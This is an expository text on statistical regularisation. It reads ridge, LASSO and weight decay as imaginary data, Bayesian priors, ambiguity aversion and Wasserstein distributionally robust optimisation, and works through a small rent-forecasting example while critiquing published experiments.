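An absolute-value penalty comes from a fixed p_0 if the loss is the absolute error. An imaginary observation with x_j = 1, all other inputs zero and y = 0 has a loss of |θ_j|, and one such observation for each input gives Σ|θ_j|. So a forecaster who uses a LASSO penalty can be ambiguity-neutral when minimising absolute errors but not when minimising squared errors, because the shape of the penalty has to come from the shape of the loss.

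Weight decay, the usual name for a squared-length penalty on the weights of a neural network, cannot always be written as an average loss over imaginary data. In a linear version of the earlier classifier, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y θ·x)). If the imaginary labels are fair coin tosses and the single input is 1 or −1, the average loss is close to log 2 + θ²/8 for small θ, so it resembles weight decay. After subtracting log 2, the average is 0.12 at θ = 1, where θ²/8 is 0.125, but only 4.3 at θ = 10, where θ²/8 is 12.5. The mismatch at large θ remains for any p_0, because this loss never exceeds log 2 + |θ·x|. Its average can therefore grow only in proportion to the length of θ, whereas weight decay grows with the square.

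Polson and Sokolov deliberately construct imaginary data for logistic regression, where the output is the probability of a response. They ask an expert for probabilities at chosen input values and turn the answers into imaginary trials. In a simulated drug trial with 300 patients, they added ten imaginary patients on placebo, one of whom responded, and ten on the top dose, three of whom responded. Compared with a flat prior, this narrowed the 95% credible intervals by 3–6% and moved the average estimates by at most 0.3 percentage points. With or without the imaginary patients, the model estimated the placebo response rate at 15–16% instead of the true 10%, because it fitted a straight line on the log-odds scale to a dose-response curve that levels off.

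The imaginary responses must also vary. If every imaginary case had the label 1, the forecaster could keep lowering the penalty by making θ·x larger, and the penalty would push some coefficients away from zero. *Regularization Using Synthetic Data for High-Dimensional Inference* (2024) rules this out by requiring a minimum probability of synthetic responses on each side.

For neural networks, no p_0 can reproduce weight decay, because the penalty can differ between two networks with identical outputs. Many networks use units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If you multiply all the weights and the constant feeding into such a unit by 10, and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network still computes the same function. It therefore has the same loss on every data point, real or imaginary, and the same risk under every distribution, but the squared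 length of its weights has changed.

We can restore the expected-utility reading for any penalty, including weight decay and the LASSO, by counting the penalty as part of the loss. For weight decay, h(θ, ξ) becomes h(θ, ξ) + λ‖θ‖². The learner then trusts p_n and dislikes large weights for their own sake. This is formally correct, but the penalty now describes her tastes instead of her beliefs, and she is again certain that she has seen every kind of data point.

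### Normal priors, noise and synthetic data

Textbooks usually explain ridge regression with a prior on θ. They assume that y = θ·x plus normal noise of variance σ², and that each coefficient is normal with mean zero and variance τ². The negative logarithm of the posterior density is then

Σ_i (y_i − θ·x_i)²/(2σ²) + ‖θ‖²/(2τ²)

plus a constant. Multiplying by 2σ² shows that the most probable θ, known as the posterior mode, is the ridge solution with α = σ²/τ². *The Mondrian Process for Machine Learning* (2015) introduces ridge regression in this way. For the four flats, σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.5 give the slope of 1.67 again. The posterior is normal, so its mode is also its mean, which is the best estimate under squared error. *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks* (2025) gives the corresponding result for a penalty that pulls θ towards some value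 other than zero.

The textbook forecaster and the one with the Dirichlet process choose the same line but expect different rents. The textbook forecaster believes that rents follow a line, whose slope she puts at 1.67 give or take 0.29. She expects 1.67 for a flat with x = 1 and 2.5 for one with x = 1.5. The forecaster with the Dirichlet process has seen two flats with x = 1 and expects the next flat of that size to rent for their average, 2. She expects a flat with x = 1.5 to rent for the city average, which is zero on this scale, because the only flats of unseen sizes in her trusted distribution come from p_0. If she could use any curve, she would forecast 2 at x = 1, 4 at x = 2 and zero everywhere else. She generalises sensibly from two sizes to a third only because she has to use a straight line.

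The textbook reading also covers the LASSO, through a Laplace prior, whose density has a sharp peak at zero. The LASSO solution is then the posterior mode, but the estimate that minimises expected squared error in θ is the posterior mean. A posterior mean is hardly ever exactly zero, so a Bayesian with this prior and this loss would not drop any inputs.

A third forecaster might reach the slope of 1.67 by training with added noise. She copies each flat many times, adds independent noise with mean zero and variance s² to the area in every copy, and leaves the rent alone. Her expected loss on a flat (x, y) is

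E[(y − θ(x + noise))²] = (y − θx)² + s²θ²,

so s² = 0.5 gives the same criterion as before. Her trusted distribution is a blurred version of the sample, and she expects flats of similar size to have similar rents. Squared error can't distinguish these beliefs. With the classification loss above, the effect of input noise depends on where the real data lie, so in general it matches neither weight decay nor a fixed set of imaginary cases.

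Imaginary data can also come from a generative AI model. O'Hagan and Ročková (2025), in *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference*, centre a Dirichlet process on such a model's output. Li, Kankanala and Ročková (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood with Generative AI*, extend the approach to parameters that economists define by equations between averages instead of by a loss. They use it to predict returns from overnight news headlines, and report that the synthetic data helped to regularise the estimates where no informative prior on the parameter was available. For a linear model with squared error, the penalty from a synthetic sample is a quadratic centred on the coefficients that best fit that sample.

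With a generator, α is a rather blunt control. Suppose synthetic rents are all 10% too high but otherwise accurate. Lowering α reduces the harm from this error but also discards useful information. It would be better to correct the rents. *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors* (2026) makes this objection to relying on α alone.

*Catalytic Priors* (2022) generates the imaginary data from a simpler statistical model. The forecaster fits the simple model to the observed data, simulates new responses from it and gives them reduced weight when she fits the full model. In linear regression this again amounts to a normal prior on the coefficients. Polson and Sokolov point out that such a prior adapts to the data without adding any outside knowledge. The forecaster still acts on one trusted distribution, but that distribution isn't a Bayesian update of anything she believed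 beforehand, because the real sample has also shaped the imaginary one.

### Data from several sources

Suppose the forecaster wants a separate line for each district of the city. She could pool all the flats, which ignores differences between districts, or fit each district alone, which wastes information. Bariletto and colleagues compromise by using a hierarchical Dirichlet process. The distribution p_s for district s follows a Dirichlet process with concentration α_s and a centre p_0 shared by all districts. This centre is also unknown and follows a Dirichlet process with concentration α_0 and a fixed centre H.

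Let N_s be the number of flats in district s, N the number in the whole city and p_N the empirical distribution of all N. If no two observations coincide, the predictive distribution for district s gives weight N_s/(α_s + N_s) to the district's own flats and the rest to

N/(α_0 + N) · p_N + α_0/(α_0 + N) · H.

So the imaginary flats for one district come partly from the real flats of the whole city. With squared error and a standard normal H, the forecaster minimises the sum of the district's total loss, α_s/(α_0 + N) times the city's total loss, and a ridge penalty of α_sα_0/(α_0 + N) · ‖θ‖².

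Let the four flats above be one district, and suppose a second has six flats for which the sum of x² and the sum of xy are both 20, so that least squares gives a slope of 1. Take α_s = 2 for the first district and α_0 = 10. Of its two imaginary flats, one now comes from the city's ten real flats and the other from H. The best slope for the first district is

(20 + 4)/(10 + 3 + 1) ≈ 1.71,

slightly above the earlier 1.67, because half of the pull towards zero has become a pull towards the city-wide slope of 1.33. If α_0 becomes very large, H supplies all the imaginary flats and the slope returns to 1.67. If α_s becomes very large instead, the district's own flats count only as part of the pooled sample, and the slope falls to 40/(30 + 10) = 1.

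### How informative a prior is and how far to trust it

A larger α pulls the centre of the forecaster's posterior towards p_0 and also makes the posterior more concentrated, because the concentration after n observations is α + n. α is therefore not simply her confidence in p_0. Rosa, Arbel and Nguyen (2026), in *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty*, separate the two effects for parametric models. They choose the posterior that minimises expected loss on the data plus γ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another) from the prior. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, γ = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. Rosa and colleagues describe γ as confidence in the prior, and their full method allows a different γ for each part of a model.

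Their simplest example has a prior worth N_0 imaginary observations. After n real ones, the posterior is as concentrated as if it rested on N_0 + n/γ observations, and the prior guess has a weight of γN_0/(γN_0 + n). With four real observations:

| N_0 | γ | Effective sample size | Weight on the prior guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.20 |

Adding imaginary observations and lowering γ both raise the effective sample size to 10, but the first moves the estimate towards the prior guess and the second towards the data. Setting γ = 0.5 amounts to counting each real observation twice, which is why the person in the last row ends up more certain of the answer despite having less confidence in her prior.

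Rosa and colleagues were inspired by models of ambiguity aversion, which contain a similar formula, but they acknowledge that it has a different effect there. In those models, a person shifts probability towards distributions under which her choice does badly, whereas Rosa and colleagues' posterior shifts it towards parameters that fit the data well. A low γ therefore means trusting the prior less relative to the data, and doesn't necessarily make anyone more averse to ambiguity.

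An ambiguity-neutral forecaster predicting the next observation under squared error has no use for the second control, since she ignores the spread of her beliefs. Only the weight on the prior guess affects her forecast, and she could also get the 0.20 in the last row with N_0 = 1 and γ = 1. A small α would only give the imaginary flats less weight in the mixture, without making her sceptical of the distribution she ends up with.

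## What an ambiguity-averse learner does differently

An ambiguity-averse forecaster can hold the same beliefs as a neutral one and still choose differently. Suppose both think two data distributions are equally likely. Choice A has a risk of 0.10 under the first distribution and 0.50 under the second, while choice B has a risk of 0.32 under both. The average risk is 0.30 for A and 0.32 for B, so the neutral forecaster takes A, but the averse one may accept an extra 0.02 of average risk to rule out a risk of 0.50. Economists have proposed several criteria for how much extra she should accept, and at least three of them have a counterpart in machine learning.

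### Three ways to relax independence

The independence axiom rules out valuing a hedge. Theories of ambiguity aversion replace it with the condition that if a person is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of the two is at least as good as either. Bariletto and colleagues describe three theories that satisfy this condition and match each to a way of fitting models.

| Theory | What the learner minimises | Counterpart in machine learning |
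|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | The highest R_p(θ) over a set of distributions | DRO over an ambiguity set |
| Variational preferences | The highest value of R_p(θ) minus a penalty on p | Penalised DRO |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion | The Q-average of φ(R_p(θ)), with φ convex | Smooth DRO with a Bayesian posterior |

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the maxmin theory in 1989. They kept independence only for mixtures with a constant act, which gives the same outcome in every state and so can't serve as a hedge. A person who meets their axioms acts as if she had a set of distributions in mind and judged each act by its lowest expected utility over that set. For a learner, the worst case is the highest risk, so she solves

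min_θ max_{p ∈ 𝒫} R_p(θ).

This is the usual form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), and 𝒫 is its ambiguity set. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the method to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so a set defined by these two quantities always includes some implausible distributions. Later work therefore often defines the set as all distributions within some distance of the empirical distribution p_n, and reduces that distance as data accumulate.

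If the forecaster in the example allows the second distribution any probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst case for A is 0.34, and she chooses B. If she narrows the range to 0.47 to 0.53, the worst case for A is 0.312, and she chooses A. A wide range could mean that she knows little about the odds or that she is very cautious, and we can't tell which from the range alone.

Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini weakened independence further in 2006. In their theory, the person considers every distribution but subtracts a penalty for implausible ones. The learning counterpart is

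min_θ max_p {R_p(θ) − λD(p, p̂)},

where D measures the distance of p from a reference distribution p̂, such as p_n, and λ sets the price of moving away from it. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the ambiguity set and infinite outside.

Unlike a maxmin or neutral learner, a learner with a finite penalty may choose differently when the stakes change. Suppose the penalty for giving the second distribution a probability of w instead of 0.5 is (w − 0.5)². The worst case for A is at w = 0.7, where its penalised risk is 0.38 − 0.04 = 0.34, so she chooses B. If all the losses are divided by ten and the penalty stays the same, the worst case for A moves to w = 0.52. A's penalised risk is then 0.0304, so she prefers A to B, which is at 0.032.

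The third theory, which Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, keeps the second-order distribution Q. A person who fits this theory minimises the average introduced earlier to express a dislike of ambiguity,

E_{p∼Q}[φ(R_p(θ))],

where φ is increasing and convex. This keeps the ambiguity she perceives (Q) apart from her attitude to it (φ), which the maxmin set can't do. The price is that the theory derives Q and φ from bets on which distribution is true, which are hard to settle.

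Bariletto and Ho turn this theory into a learning method by using a Dirichlet process posterior for Q.

### From the average to the worst case

For φ they use the function φ(t) = β exp(t/β) − β, where a smaller β means stronger aversion. To compare the result with ordinary risks, we can ask what risk, if it were the same under every candidate distribution, would be just as bad. This equivalent risk is

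C_β(θ) = β log E_{p∼Q}[exp(R_p(θ)/β)],

and minimising it gives the same θ as minimising the average of φ.

With β = 0.2, choice A has an equivalent risk of

0.2 · log(½e^{0.5} + ½e^{2.5}) ≈ 0.39.

Choice B still counts as 0.32, so the forecaster now prefers B.

C_β is also the answer to a worst-case problem. An imaginary opponent may replace Q by another second-order distribution P, but pays for the change in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q:

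C_β(θ) = max_P {E_{p∼P}[R_p(θ)] − β KL(P‖Q)}.

To see why, let P* give each candidate p_j a probability proportional to Q_j exp(R_{p_j}(θ)/β). Writing out the divergence of any P from P* and rearranging gives

E_{p∼P}[R_p(θ)] − β KL(P‖Q) = C_β(θ) − β KL(P‖P*).

The last term is zero when P = P* and lowers the total otherwise, so P* is the opponent's best choice. For A with β = 0.2, the opponent raises the probability of the second distribution from 0.5 to 0.88. This raises the expected risk to 0.45, and subtracting the penalty of 0.07 leaves 0.39. For B, the opponent gains nothing by changing the probabilities.

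| β | Probability of the second distribution under P* | Equivalent risk of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (neutral) | 0.50 | 0.300 | A |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.304 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.339 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.387 | B |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.465 | B |
| 0 (maxmin) | 1.00 | 0.500 | B |

As β grows, the penalty for departing from Q keeps P close to Q, and the criterion approaches the neutral average. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the opponent can put all the probability on the worst candidate. The only remaining restriction is that P must give probability zero to anything that has probability zero under Q. The forecaster switches from A to B when β is about 1.

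This maxmin limit is extremely pessimistic when Q is a Dirichlet process posterior, because Q then spreads over almost every distribution on the support of p_0 and the sample points. Under the Bayesian bootstrap, the worst candidate puts nearly all its weight on the observation with the largest loss. If p_0 is normal and the loss is squared error, the worst-case risk is infinite for every slope, so the limit can't rank slopes. The average of φ can be infinite even before the limit. Some candidates put nearly all their weight on one imaginary flat, whose loss could be arbitrarily large, and for any β below 2 the exponential makes their contribution to the average infinite for every slope. Bariletto and Ho avoid this problem in their theorems by assuming that the loss is bounded above.

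If Q puts all its weight on one distribution p, the forecaster minimises φ(R_p(θ)). Since φ is increasing, the same θ minimises R_p(θ), however strong her aversion to ambiguity. An ambiguity-averse forecaster who is certain of p_n therefore still fits by ERM.

Under absolute error, both landlords from the earlier example forecast 0 if they are ambiguity-neutral. With β = 1, the landlord who is certain that the probability of a flat standing empty is 0.48 still forecasts 0. The one who thinks the probability is either 0.08 or 0.88 forecasts about 0.44, which gives her a risk of 0.45 in the good scenario and 0.55 in the bad one. She forecasts 0 only if β is about 8 or more.

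### Weak aversion as a variance penalty

When β is large compared with the variation in risk, the equivalent risk has a simple approximation. Let D_p be the difference between R_p(θ) and its average under Q. Since D_p averages zero, the expansion e^t ≈ 1 + t + t²/2 gives

E_Q[exp(D_p/β)] ≈ 1 + Var_Q[R_p(θ)]/(2β²).

Taking the logarithm, multiplying by β and adding back the average gives

C_β(θ) ≈ E_Q[R_p(θ)] + Var_Q[R_p(θ)]/(2β).

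The risk of A has a variance of 0.04, so with β = 0.2 the approximation gives 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, close to the exact value of 0.387. With β = 0.05 it gives 0.70, which is impossible because the worst-case risk is 0.50.

For a Dirichlet process with centre m and concentration a, we can calculate the variance of the risk from the earlier formula for the variance of an event's probability. Applying that formula to two disjoint events A and B and to their union shows that their probabilities have covariance −m(A)m(B)/(a + 1). Now suppose the loss takes the value h_j on the set A_j, so that the risk is Σ h_j p(A_j). Adding up the variances and covariances gives

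[Σ h_j² m(A_j) − (Σ h_j m(A_j))²]/(a + 1),

which is the variance of the loss on a single data point drawn from m, divided by a + 1. The posterior has concentration α + n and centre p_Q, so

C_β(θ) ≈ R_{p_Q}(θ) + Var_{p_Q}[h(θ, ξ)] / (2β(α + n + 1)).

An averse forecaster therefore gives up some average performance in exchange for losses that vary less from one data point to the next. Her aversion loses its effect as n grows, even if β stays fixed, because the posterior concentrates around the true distribution. Bariletto and Ho prove that, for a continuous and bounded loss, the criterion at each θ approaches φ of the true risk. Some of their other convergence results also require β to grow with n, because their bound on the variance of the risk doesn't shrink. By the formula above, the variance itself shrinks in proportion to 1/(α + n + 1), which suggests that a fixed β would be enough.

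As with the landlords, a neutral forecaster who dislikes large losses can arrive at the same fit. If she replaces each loss h by exp(h/κ), she approximately minimises R_{p_Q}(θ) + Var_{p_Q}[h(θ, ξ)]/(2κ), which matches the averse forecaster's criterion when κ = β(α + n + 1). With more data of the same kind, their criteria would differ, because the variance penalty would fade for the averse forecaster but stay the same for the neutral one.

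For the four flats from the ridge example, with α = 2, the neutral slope is 1.67, while the approximation with β = 10 gives about 1.64. A steeper slope makes the losses on the imaginary flats both larger on average and more variable, so aversion shrinks the slope further towards zero. But a neutral forecaster could get the same slope by raising α from 2 to about 2.2.

### What the experiments compared

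With a Dirichlet process posterior, the average of φ has no closed form. Bariletto and Ho approximate it by drawing a few hundred distributions from the posterior, each consisting of 50 weighted data points, some from the sample and some imaginary. They then minimise the average of φ over these distributions by stochastic gradient descent. Each step takes one distribution p and moves θ in the direction that lowers the risk under p, with the step size scaled by exp(R_p(θ)/β), so distributions under which the current θ does badly have more influence.

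Bariletto and Ho's main simulation has 200 samples of 100 observations each. There are 90 features with pairwise correlations of 0.3, but only the first five affect the response, each with a coefficient of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Bariletto and Ho compare the averse method with β = 1, its neutral version (ridge regression) and ordinary least squares on 5,000 test observations per sample. They try four values of α and show the means and standard deviations in bar charts. They report that the averse method improved average performance and, above all, made it less variable.

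Least squares is easy to beat here. With 90 coefficients and 100 observations, its expected squared error on new data is 2.75, compared with 0.25 for someone who knew the true coefficients. Comparing the ambiguity-averse learner with ridge is more interesting, since the two use the same p_0 and α and should differ only in β.

However, Bariletto and Ho divide the squared error by 1,000 to keep the computation stable. As with the penalised learner above, this changes how averse the method is, and their β of 1 corresponds to 1,000 on the original scale. Gradient descent starts with all coefficients at zero, where the expected squared error is 11.25. A distribution with twice that risk would get only about 1% more weight in the first step, and differences in weight shrink as the fit improves. Aversion this weak can hardly explain a visible advantage over ridge. But gradient descent also takes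 very short steps here, so if it stops before it converges, the coefficients remain too small, much as they would with a larger penalty. This could explain the advantage if Bariletto and Ho solved the ridge problem exactly.

In a logistic regression experiment with a similar design, the ambiguity-averse method again had a lower and less variable test loss than either a squared-length penalty or no penalty, and its coefficients were smaller. The unpenalised version is an even weaker baseline here, because with 90 features and 100 cases, some combination of the features will almost certainly separate the two classes perfectly, and the coefficients can then grow without limit. The loss was again divided by 1,000, with β = 1, so the same doubt applies.

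Another simulation estimated a mean of 0 from ten good observations and three outliers centred on 5. The averse method came closer to 0 than the neutral one, but its criterion should push the estimate towards the outliers, because it gives extra weight to the distributions with the highest risk, which are those with many outliers. Gradient descent started at 0, the correct answer, so stopping early would have helped. Bariletto and colleagues repeated both regression simulations in 2025 but left this one out.

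An additional experiment fits the theory better. It replaced 5% of the observations in the linear simulation with draws from a very different distribution. As training went on, the ambiguity-averse criterion fell and levelled off, but the error on new data grew and became unstable, until the method did worse than least squares. The remedy was to drop a fixed share of the worst-fitting observations at every step, which brought the error back below that of least squares. The learner then ignores the observations that an ambiguity-averse criterion would emphasise, so someone has to decide beforehand how many are likely to be errors.

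Bariletto and Ho tested the methods on real data from three public datasets. The first contains diabetes diagnoses and eight features for 768 women, the second contains quality scores and eleven features for 4,898 wines, and the third contains drinking habits and five blood test results for 345 people. They set aside 200 or 300 observations for training and split them into batches of 20 or 30. They trained each method on each batch and measured its average loss on the observations outside the training set. The table gives the mean of this loss over the batches, in thousandths, with the standard deviation in brackets.

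| Data | Batches | No penalty | Absolute-value penalty | Averse method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 15 of 20 | 14.2 (12.7) | 0.7 (0.062) | 0.6 (0.040) |
| Wine | 10 of 30 | 1.4 (0.4) | 0.9 (0.080) | 0.9 (0.060) |
| Liver | 10 of 20 | 1.2 (0.5) | 0.9 (0.1) | 0.7 (0.067) |

The averse method's standard deviation is 25–36% lower than the absolute-value penalty's, but each standard deviation is computed from only ten or fifteen batches, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The losses seem to include the factor of 1/1,000. If so, the penalised logistic regression had a loss of about 0.7 on the diabetes data, no better than the 0.69 from giving every woman a 50% chance of the disease.

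More importantly, these tests don't include the neutral version of the method. The averse method's penalty has a different shape from the absolute-value penalty and comes from p_0, and its φ is curved. Any of these three differences could have produced the lower spread. The same problem affects the 2025 simulations with two data sources, which use 95 features, five of them relevant, and 100 observations per source. An averse hierarchical method did better than least squares and than averse methods that pooled the sources or kept them apart. The simulations didn't include a neutral hierarchical method, so the improvement may come from sharing data between the sources and have little to do with aversion.

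### Tuning by average performance

In the tests on real data, Bariletto and Ho chose both α and the strength of the absolute-value penalty by cross-validation. This is fairer than comparing the methods at arbitrary settings, but it makes an advantage from aversion harder to detect. If aversion mostly adds shrinkage, as it does for the four flats, a tuned neutral method can get the same shrinkage from a larger α. A proper test would tune the neutral and averse methods separately and compare the mean and spread of their losses. The simulations gave both methods the same α, so an averse method could do better there just because that α was too small.

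Cross-validation also judges each setting by its average loss, as a neutral person would. If the forecaster used it to choose β too, she would be averse only to the extent that aversion lowered the average loss. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) shows what this can miss. It studies penalised DRO with a parameter δ, where δ = 0 means no robustness, and estimates performance on new data by resampling.

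In one of their examples, they choose a portfolio of ten assets using only 50 monthly returns, so there is a lot of ambiguity. Average utility is still highest at δ = 0, so tuning by the average would select no robustness. With δ = 3, average utility falls by 0.07% and its variance by 42%. In the other example, a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases, the average is best at δ = 0.2, where it is 1.1% better than without robustness and the variance is 33% lower. At δ = 0.4, the average is about the same as without robustness, but the variance is almost 40% lower.

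Gotoh and colleagues prove that, whenever rewards are concave, a little robustness reduces the variance by much more than it changes the mean. They recommend plotting the mean against the variance for different values of δ and using the curve to choose δ. They also warn against setting δ by a conventional confidence level such as 95%, which gave very conservative portfolios in their example. The data can show how much average performance would be lost by reducing the variance, but the forecaster still has to decide whether the reduction is worth that loss.

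## Why the same estimator can also be read as robust

With squared error, the LASSO criterion is not an expected loss under any fixed distribution, but a close relative of it is exactly a worst-case loss over distributions near the sample. The same is true of criteria with several other penalties, including some penalties that can also be interpreted as imaginary data added to the sample.

### An opponent who moves the data

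The best-known result of this kind is due to Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference And Applications to Machine Learning*. It concerns the square-root LASSO, which minimises

√R_{p_n}(θ) + λ Σ|θ_j|,

where R_{p_n}(θ) is the average squared error on the sample. In the matching worst-case problem, an imaginary opponent starts from p_n and turns it into another distribution p by moving probability from the observed data points to other places. Each move has a cost, here the squared distance, and the transport cost D(p, p_n) is the lowest average cost of getting from p_n to p. Its square root is the Wasserstein distance of order 2. The opponent may change the inputs but not the output y, because Blanchet and colleagues set the cost of changing y to infinity. The ambiguity set is a ball around the sample, made up of every distribution that costs at most δ to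 reach. They prove that

min_θ max_{D(p, p_n) ≤ δ} R_p(θ) = min_θ (√R_{p_n}(θ) + √δ‖θ‖)².

Squaring the bracket does not change which θ is best, so the maxmin learner minimises a penalised criterion with weight √δ. The norm ‖θ‖ depends on how we measure the opponent's moves. If we measure them by the largest change in any one input, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute coefficients and the result is the square-root LASSO. If we measure them by straight-line distance, ‖θ‖ is the length of θ and the result is the square-root version of ridge, which is the same as the square-root LASSO when there is only one input.

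For one input the proof is short. Suppose the line misses flat i by r_i = y_i − θx_i. If the opponent moves the flat's area by Δ_i, the error becomes r_i − θΔ_i. By the triangle inequality, the root of the average squared error is then at most

√(average of r_i²) + |θ|√(average of Δ_i²),

and the budget limits the last root to √δ. The opponent reaches this bound by moving each flat in proportion to its error, in the direction that makes the error larger.

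The four flats in the ridge example have areas x = 1, 1, 2, 2 and y = 1, 3, 3, 5. If δ is about 0.543, the best slope is 1.67, the same as with two imaginary flats. At this slope, the opponent raises the average loss from 1.28 to 5.57 by changing the areas to 1.43, 0.13, 2.22 and 0.91.

### From square-root to ordinary penalties

Setting the derivatives of the two criteria to zero shows how square-root ridge relates to ordinary ridge. They have the same solution θ̂ if the ordinary penalty λ‖θ‖² has the weight

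λ = √δ · √R_{p_n}(θ̂) / ‖θ̂‖.

For the four flats this is 0.737 · 1.130 / 1.667 = 0.5, which equals α/n in the ridge example. For the LASSO the matching weight is 2√δ · √R_{p_n}(θ̂), so a δ of about 0.06 reproduces the earlier LASSO slope of 1.9. The square-root and ordinary versions therefore produce the same set of fits, but the ordinary weight that matches a given δ depends on the data.

This dependence is useful. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024) explain in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* that the right weight for the ordinary LASSO depends on how noisy the outputs are, which a forecaster rarely knows. With the square root, she can choose the weight without knowing the noise level. If the noise doubles, √R_{p_n} roughly doubles, and so does the matching ordinary weight.

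The correspondence fails at the extremes. A linear model with more coefficients than observations can usually fit the sample perfectly. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, show that the robust solution is such a perfect fit whenever the ball is small enough, so guarding against nearby distributions does not always prevent one. The matching ordinary weight is then zero. If the ball is large enough, the robust solution is θ = 0, which happens for the four flats when δ reaches about 2.3. Ordinary ridge gives neither solution with a positive, finite weight.

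Ordinary ridge has an exact worst-case form of its own, which Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Tikhonov Regularization is Optimal Transport Robust under Martingale Constraints*, found by restricting the opponent further. Under a martingale constraint, the opponent may scatter each data point around its original position but may not shift its average. For our flats, the cross term between r_i and the scatter then averages out, so the worst case is

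R_{p_n}(θ) + δθ².

With δ = 0.5, this is the ridge criterion again. An ambiguity-neutral forecaster who trains on copies of the flats with random noise of variance 0.5 added to their areas uses exactly the same criterion.

### When the equivalence holds

These results depend on the loss, the model and the moves open to the opponent. For linear models, they give the following worst cases.

| Loss | What the opponent may do | Worst case |
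|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Move inputs, at squared distance | (√R_{p_n}(θ) + √δ‖θ‖)² |
| Squared error | Move inputs and outputs, at squared distance | The same with ‖(−θ, 1)‖ in place of ‖θ‖ |
| Squared error | Scatter inputs without shifting their average | R_{p_n}(θ) + δ‖θ‖² |
| Logistic loss | Move inputs, at plain distance | R_{p_n}(θ) + δ‖θ‖ |

The worst-case risk depends heavily on how the opponent's changes are measured. With squared error, if a change is measured by the probability moved times the plain distance, the worst-case risk is infinite for every slope except zero. The opponent can move a tiny share ε of the probability a long way L, which uses εL of the allowed total but adds about εθ²L² to the risk. If εL stays fixed while L grows, the risk grows without bound.

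Stefansson and colleagues therefore study costs that grow at least with the square of the distance. They show that the opponent in effect gives observation i a budget t_i and raises its error from |r_i| to |r_i| + t_i‖θ‖. At order 2, where the cost is the squared distance, larger errors get larger budgets, which gives the square-root LASSO or square-root ridge. At infinite order, every observation gets the same budget. This is adversarial training, which fits a model to inputs altered to do the most harm within a fixed limit per input. In this formulation, δ limits the distance itself instead of its square, so the penalty weight at order 2 is δ instead of √δ.

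Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, prove the logistic result more generally, for linear classifiers with any loss whose steepness has a finite maximum and approaches it far from the data. The penalty is then the radius times that maximum steepness times ‖θ‖. When the order is above 1, even a loss with a finite maximum steepness can need extra conditions. For quantile regression, which weights forecasts that are too high and too low differently, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) obtains a penalty form only after choosing the best intercept.

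For non-linear models such as neural networks, Gao and colleagues obtain an approximation for small balls. Its penalty measures how quickly the loss changes with the data, not the size of the weights. Weight decay has no exact worst-case reading, because the weight-decay penalty can differ between two networks with identical outputs. The same reason ruled out reading it as imaginary data.

### Three forecasters with the same slope

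Blanchet and colleagues point out that every solution to the robust problem is also the ordinary optimum for some distribution in the ball. For the four flats, the distribution the opponent chooses is one example. It moves the areas to 1.43, 0.13, 2.22 and 0.91 and keeps the original rents, and ordinary least squares on these data gives a slope of 1.67. So we can't tell from this slope whether a forecaster is averse to ambiguity around the data, trusts a mixture of the sample and imaginary flats, or trusts the moved flats.

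This is consistent with the earlier finding that no fixed belief produces the LASSO criterion. To produce the criterion, a fixed belief would have to match it at every θ, but here the belief only has to lead to the same choice. We therefore can't distinguish the forecasters by their choice alone.

| Forecaster | Slope | Loss she reports at that slope | Choice between slopes 1 and 2.2 | Slope under absolute error |
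|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, trusts sample and imaginary flats | 1.67 | 2.11 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Neutral, trusts the moved flats | 1.67 | 5.57 | 2.2 | 1.35 |
| Averse, guards against the whole ball | 1.67 | 5.57 | 1 | 1.5 |

The forecaster with imaginary flats treats the reported loss as a forecast, while the averse forecaster treats it as an upper limit over the ball. But someone who trusts the moved flats forecasts exactly the loss that the averse forecaster treats as a limit.

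Restricting the choice of slopes works better here. Under any fixed belief, expected squared error is a parabola in θ, so both neutral forecasters prefer whichever slope is closer to 1.67. The averse forecaster prefers 1, because the opponent can increase the error more when the line is steeper.

Changing the loss can also help distinguish the two forecasters, because the neutral one keeps her distribution while the averse one keeps her ball of distributions and looks for a new worst case. Under absolute error, the averse forecaster's penalty becomes √δ|θ|, and the neutral forecaster's penalty, which comes from the imaginary flats, becomes about 0.4√(1 + θ²). The penalties differ, but both happen to give a slope of 1.5 on this small sample, so even changing the loss might not tell the forecasters apart.

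The readings of ordinary ridge are even harder to tell apart. Under squared error, the neutral forecaster who adds noise to the areas and the averse one whose opponent may only scatter them report the same loss, 2.67, and rank all slopes identically. We could distinguish them only by using a different loss, such as absolute error. For a flat exactly on the line, normal noise with standard deviation s adds about 0.8|θ|s to the expected absolute error, whereas the worst scatter with the same standard deviation adds |θ|s.

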